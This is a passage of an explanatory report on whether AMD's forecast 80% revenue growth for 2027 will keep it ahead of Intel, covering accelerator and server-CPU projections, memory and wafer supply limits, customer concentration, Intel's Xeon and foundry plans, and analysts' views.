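| Server CPUs | 17 to 21 | double | 34 to 42 |
| Accelerators and related products | 12 to 16 | more than double | at least 33 to 41 |
| Everything else | 19 | less than 20% of total | about 19 |

The last accelerator figure is the data center total minus CPU revenue. To reach it, accelerator revenue would have to grow to about two and a half times its 2026 level.

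Revenue from the other businesses would stay about level. That is consistent with Su's expectation that growth in data centers and embedded chips would outweigh falling PC sales, as reported in *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (郑, 2026), a Chinese report on the November call.

To reach $94 billion in revenue in 2027, AMD would have to grow by about 13% every quarter, from $17 billion a quarter to about $28 billion by the end of the year. It grew 13% in the second quarter of 2026 and 16% in the third, and it forecasts 27% for the fourth. Keeping up that pace for another year would be difficult because AMD would be starting from a much higher level of revenue.

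In August, according to Eastmoney, AMD expected its server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027. By November it expected 100%, and that change alone adds $5–6 billion to its revenue forecast. 郑 reports that AMD's new forecast for total growth is more than double the rate it predicted in late 2025.

Su attributed the increase to larger orders and more supply, which makes it better founded than a general prediction about AI. But a forecast for a whole year is less reliable than one for a quarter already under way. For example, new export limits cost AMD an estimated $1.5 billion of sales in 2025, and AMD could not have predicted those limits from its orders.

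### What does the 2027 forecast depend on?

AMD needs enough memory, wafers, substrates and packaging. 郑 reports that Su said demand still exceeded supply. She also said that parts other than memory were becoming more expensive.

Memory may be the hardest to secure. AMD's customers plan to install about 3 GW of its equipment in 2027. At 550,000 accelerators per gigawatt, with 432 GB in each, that would take about 713 million GB of high-bandwidth memory. The same factory capacity could make enough ordinary memory for about 134 million laptops with 16 GB each, which is more than half the number of PCs now sold in a year.

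AMD has taken some precautions. In its first-quarter release, AMD (2026) announced that Samsung would supply memory for the MI455X. It also listed memory among possible shortages, which it had not done in February.

TSMC makes both AMD's accelerator chiplets and the cores for its EPYC server CPUs, so AMD must obtain more advanced wafers for both businesses. If it can't, it will have to choose between them. An accelerator brings in far more revenue than a CPU, but it uses much more silicon and needs scarce memory, so favoring accelerators wouldn't necessarily give AMD the highest profit.

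Customers also need buildings, electricity and money. Su says AMD knows which data centers its GPUs are going to. That is useful evidence about buildings and electricity but weaker evidence about money, because a customer's finances can change after it has planned a site, as OpenAI's revenue shortfall shows.

A few large buyers account for most of the planned 3 GW, so a delay by one of them could seriously slow AMD's growth. AMD's forecasts imply revenue of $11 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt, so a one-year delay to 1 GW would reduce its 2027 revenue from $94 billion to between $80 billion and $83 billion, and its growth from 80% to between 53% and 59%.

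AMD would still be far ahead of Intel in that case. If Intel's revenue stayed at $61.7 billion in 2027, AMD would need to grow only 18% to match it, and could lose 2.3 to 2.9 of the 3 GW before Intel caught up. If Intel instead grew another 17%, to about $72 billion, AMD could lose 1.6 to 2.0 GW.

The lead is therefore much safer than the growth forecast, provided that customers don't all cut back together. They might, because OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the others are all betting on rising demand for AI. A general fall in AI spending is the most plausible way for Intel to regain the lead quickly. It would reduce AMD's sales of both accelerators and server CPUs. Intel would lose Xeon sales too, but memory would become cheaper, which would help the PC market, and Intel depends on PCs more than AMD does.

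### How could Intel catch up?

Intel's most immediate opportunity is to make more Xeons. Blackwood reports that the share sale Intel launched in August at $20 billion raised $23 billion. That is more than one and a half times what Intel spent on property and equipment in 2025. The extra $3 billion is 15% of the original amount, the usual size of the option that lets banks sell more shares when demand is strong.

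Intel has also announced that it will invest €5 billion to make more current and future Xeons on its Intel 3 process. In the second quarter it launched Xeon 6+, its first server processor made on the newer 18A process. Using two processes gives Intel more capacity than Intel 3 alone, although Xeon 6+ needs the same scarce kind of substrate.

These investments could let Intel catch up if AMD stopped growing. To match AMD at $17 billion a quarter, Intel would need about 10% more revenue than it forecasts for the fourth quarter. It would get that if PC sales returned to their third-quarter level, or if data center revenue rose 19%.

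Intel would find it far harder to match AMD's 2027 forecast. If its PC group brought in $6.5 billion a quarter and its smaller businesses $1.1 billion, its data center group would need about $15.9 billion, twice its likely revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. Even if PC revenue recovered to the second quarter's $8.9 billion, the data center group would still need about $13.5 billion, 71% more than its likely fourth-quarter revenue. Intel doesn't expect PC revenue to recover that far before mid-2027, so the recovery could help for only part of the year.

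Intel could also sell more manufacturing to other companies. Its two main offers are 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, and 14A, the next generation. In the second quarter 18A-P entered risk production, which means Intel began making wafers before it had finished proving that the process is reliable.

Intel released version 0.9 of its 14A process design kit in October, which contains the rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for the process. Customers usually wait for version 1.0 before committing to a final design, and an advanced chip then often takes two years or more to reach volume production. Sales of 14A chips to outside customers are therefore unlikely to affect the comparison with AMD before 2028.

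Intel still has to find those customers. Blackwood notes that Intel named no new outside customer planning to use 14A in high volume in its third-quarter release, and Intel lists the search for such customers among its risks. Its foundry business brought in at most about $0.4 billion from outside customers in the third quarter. It would need almost five times that much to close a gap of $1.5 billion.

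A large foundry contract would help Intel's profits more than its revenue relative to AMD's, because it would spread factory costs over more wafers. It would also make other customers more confident that Intel will keep investing in the process.

### What do analysts expect?

Most of the published opinions favor AMD for the next year, but nearly all come from people with an interest in the matter. Su's forecasts are the most detailed, but she runs AMD and receives much of her pay in its shares. Bank of America recommends AMD's stock and expects the company to earn more from server CPUs than Intel in 2030. Investment banks also compete for fees when companies sell shares, as Intel did in August, so they may be reluctant to criticize a possible client.

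That makes their doubts about Intel more informative. Goldman Sachs named PC demand as an obstacle to Intel's recovery, according to EconoTimes, and Jefferies and Morgan Stanley expect Intel to keep losing market share. None of them disputes that demand for Xeons is strong, but they doubt that Intel can turn it into enough growth to offset weak PC demand and the cost of its factories.

Blackwood, whose firm sells market research on the chip industry, is more favorable to Intel. She sees Intel's third quarter as further evidence of a turnaround, but wants to see steady server shipments and better foundry results before calling it a turning point for the whole company.

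Investors responded more favorably to AMD's forecast than to Intel's. AMD's shares rose almost 7% in late trading after its forecast, while Intel's had fallen almost 29% the day after its own. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, so these moves aren't direct evidence about which company will have higher revenue in 2027.

Some customers would prefer a close race, since they benefit when AMD and Intel have to compete for their orders. Dominic Daninger is vice president of engineering at Nor-Tech, which builds computer systems with chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. He told Kovar that he was pleased by AMD's progress because he liked Intel to have competition, and that he hoped Intel would start doing better.
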